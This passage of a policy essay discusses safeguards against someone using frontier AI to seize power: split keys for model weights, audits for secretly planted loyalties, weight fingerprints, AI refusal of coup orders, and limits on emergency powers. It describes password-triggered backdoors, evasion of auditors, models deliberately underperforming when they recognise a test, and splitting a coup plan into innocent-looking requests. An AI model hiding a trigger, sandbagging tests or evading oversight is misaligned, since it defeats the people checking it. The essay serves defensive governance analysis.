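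MIRI's treaty would be stronger with a version of the MSADS voting rule that let a minority of members order an inspection. Neither superpower could then veto a search of its own warehouses. China and the United States might refuse to sign such a treaty, but if each could block searches of its own warehouses, the other would have little reason to trust the treaty.

### Keys that nobody holds alone

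Under any of these designs, somebody would control the remaining frontier models and could switch off everyone else's. The danger of a coup would then depend on what that person could do without other people's help.

Splitting control of a model's weights prevents any one person from unlocking the model alone. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several people. With two people, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person gets one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points fix the line and reveal the key. Curves work the same way for larger groups, so that, for example, any three of five people can unlock the model. The same group would have to approve any change to the weights or safeguards.

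Suppose each of five key holders independently has a 5% chance of giving in to a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal version of the AI. The chance that at least three give in is about 0.1%, compared with 5% if one person holds the whole key. But if the chief executive can dismiss all five, their decisions are not independent, and splitting the key may provide almost no protection. Some key holders should therefore work for other institutions, such as a court or a foreign regulator.

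A determined executive has other ways around split control. Whoever controls the machines might copy the weights while the model is running, as in MacAskill's international project. Nvidia's H100 can keep data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip, which makes copying harder but not impossible. The executive could also train a new model without the key holders' knowledge, which only a check on the company's chips would reveal. Split control also doesn't stop a user with legitimate access from asking the approved model to help with a coup.

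### Searching for a hidden loyalty

An audit for hidden loyalties could find sabotage that the key holders missed. Auditors study the training data, give the model thousands of test situations and examine its internal workings. They need a lot of access to do this well. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to the weights or training data, did not.

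That is encouraging, but a secret loyalty planted by a coup plotter would be harder to detect. The planted goal affected the model's everyday answers, whereas a secret loyalty might appear only after a password. If the password were six words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10^24 possibilities, far too many to try. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that planted behaviour can survive ordinary safety training and that some models deliberately do worse when they recognise a test. Auditors might still find the training examples that taught the password if the developer had kept honest records.

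The simplest way for a developer to deceive auditors is to show them a clean model and give the army a different one. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights, can prevent this because any change to the weights changes the code. The army would have to check for itself that its model's fingerprint matches that of the audited model, using equipment the developer doesn't control. Auditors should also avoid relying on the developer's own AI, which might have the same hidden loyalty they are trying to detect.

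### An AI that refuses

Developers could also train AI to refuse any order to help someone seize power unlawfully. This would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials have provided by disobeying such orders. It is the only safeguard discussed here that works during the coup itself, even if every inspector has failed.

A plotter could try to retrain the model, which is why this protection depends on split control. Deceiving the model might be easier. He could forge a court ruling, or ask one copy to map the guards at parliament, another to plan troop movements and a third to write a speech about an emergency. Each request might look normal on its own. The model would be harder to deceive if it could check important orders with the court or legislature through a channel the plotter didn't control.

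Gradual takeovers are the hardest case. If a leader has already filled the courts with supporters, an AI that follows the law will follow those courts' rulings. But an AI with more freedom to judge for itself might be wrong about who was breaking the law. Developers should probably train it to refuse and report but never to intervene by force. A mistaken refusal could get people killed in a real attack, so armed forces would still need people and simpler weapons that could act without it.

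### Equal tools for courts, legislatures and opponents

Judges, legislators and opposition parties would be much better able to resist the executive if they had the same AI. A court could check a 3,000-page emergency decree before it took effect. An opposition party could search the government's spending for signs of a private force, and a legislature could test its own computers for intrusions.

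The June order on frontier models reserved no such access for Congress or the courts. A law could require developers to provide that access, with a fixed computing budget, on the day any part of the executive receives a model. The executive must not be able to read the questions put to the model, or the opposition would reveal its strategy to the people it was investigating. Parties could qualify by winning a minimum number of seats or votes, so that a ruler could not choose which opponents got access. All qualifying parties could get help with law, strategy and accounting, but only a few vetted specialists could use hacking tools, under supervision.

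A hostile government could secretly supply a weaker version of the AI. Users could check for this by sending the same test problems to both services, though a careful government might recognise the tests. It could also withhold records the AI needed. And a leader with loyal troops can ignore even a strong legal argument. Equal access mainly helps people recognise a plot and organise against it while officials and soldiers are still undecided.

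### Employees who can speak, and powers that end

Inspectors often need an insider to tell them where to look. Scher and colleagues propose canceling any contract that stops an employee from reporting a violation, banning retaliation against the employee's family, and having countries offer asylum. Mehta notes that in the United States, neither the Commerce Department's export office nor CAISI has the authority to require reports of AI incidents. The EU's rules mostly don't cover tools that a company never intends to sell. So an employee who reports a violation may have no official body that is required to act on the report.

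The more people know a secret, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 99% when 500 people know and about 10% when 10 do. A plotter can therefore defeat whistleblower protection by dividing the work into small pieces or replacing employees with AI. But fear can keep even large groups silent. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them, and Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from defectors, years later. Keeping several human teams informed of every major training run would help, but only if they could reach someone outside the company.

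Emergency powers should also expire automatically. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of its technical body can tighten some limits immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. This stops an official from using a brief crisis to gain permanent control. A ruler can get around the time limit by declaring a new emergency every month, or by keeping the data and equipment after the power expires. Renewals should therefore require votes from outside the ruler's party, and the law should require inspectors to confirm that officials have deleted the data and returned the equipment.

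### When companies agree among themselves

AI companies could adopt some of these safeguards without waiting for a treaty. They could audit each other's models, warn each other about jailbreaks, or agree to pause together so that no company fell behind by being careful.

Competition law makes the last of these risky. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or to delay better products, because such agreements harm customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported that Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

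Public statements that a slowdown would be wise are much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a shared schedule for releasing models. But the lawsuit could still discourage companies from talking about safety, since a long case is expensive even for the winner.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on this problem. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their preference fits the concern about concentrated power, because under a broad exemption the largest developers could agree on "safety" standards that smaller rivals couldn't afford, or decide together which customers to refuse. Regulators could say in their guidance that developers may share jailbreaks, alerts about stolen model weights and test methods, but not prices or sales plans. They could also ask developers to publish the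 minutes of their meetings and admit smaller developers.

Guidance would protect a joint pause much less well, because it only sets out when regulators are likely to prosecute, and private customers could still sue. Companies also couldn't reliably enforce a pause themselves, since any of them could keep training in secret and none has a right to inspect the others' data centres. Congress could solve both problems by ordering the pause and sending in inspectors. The companies would then be obeying a law, and voters could vote out the legislators who wrote it.
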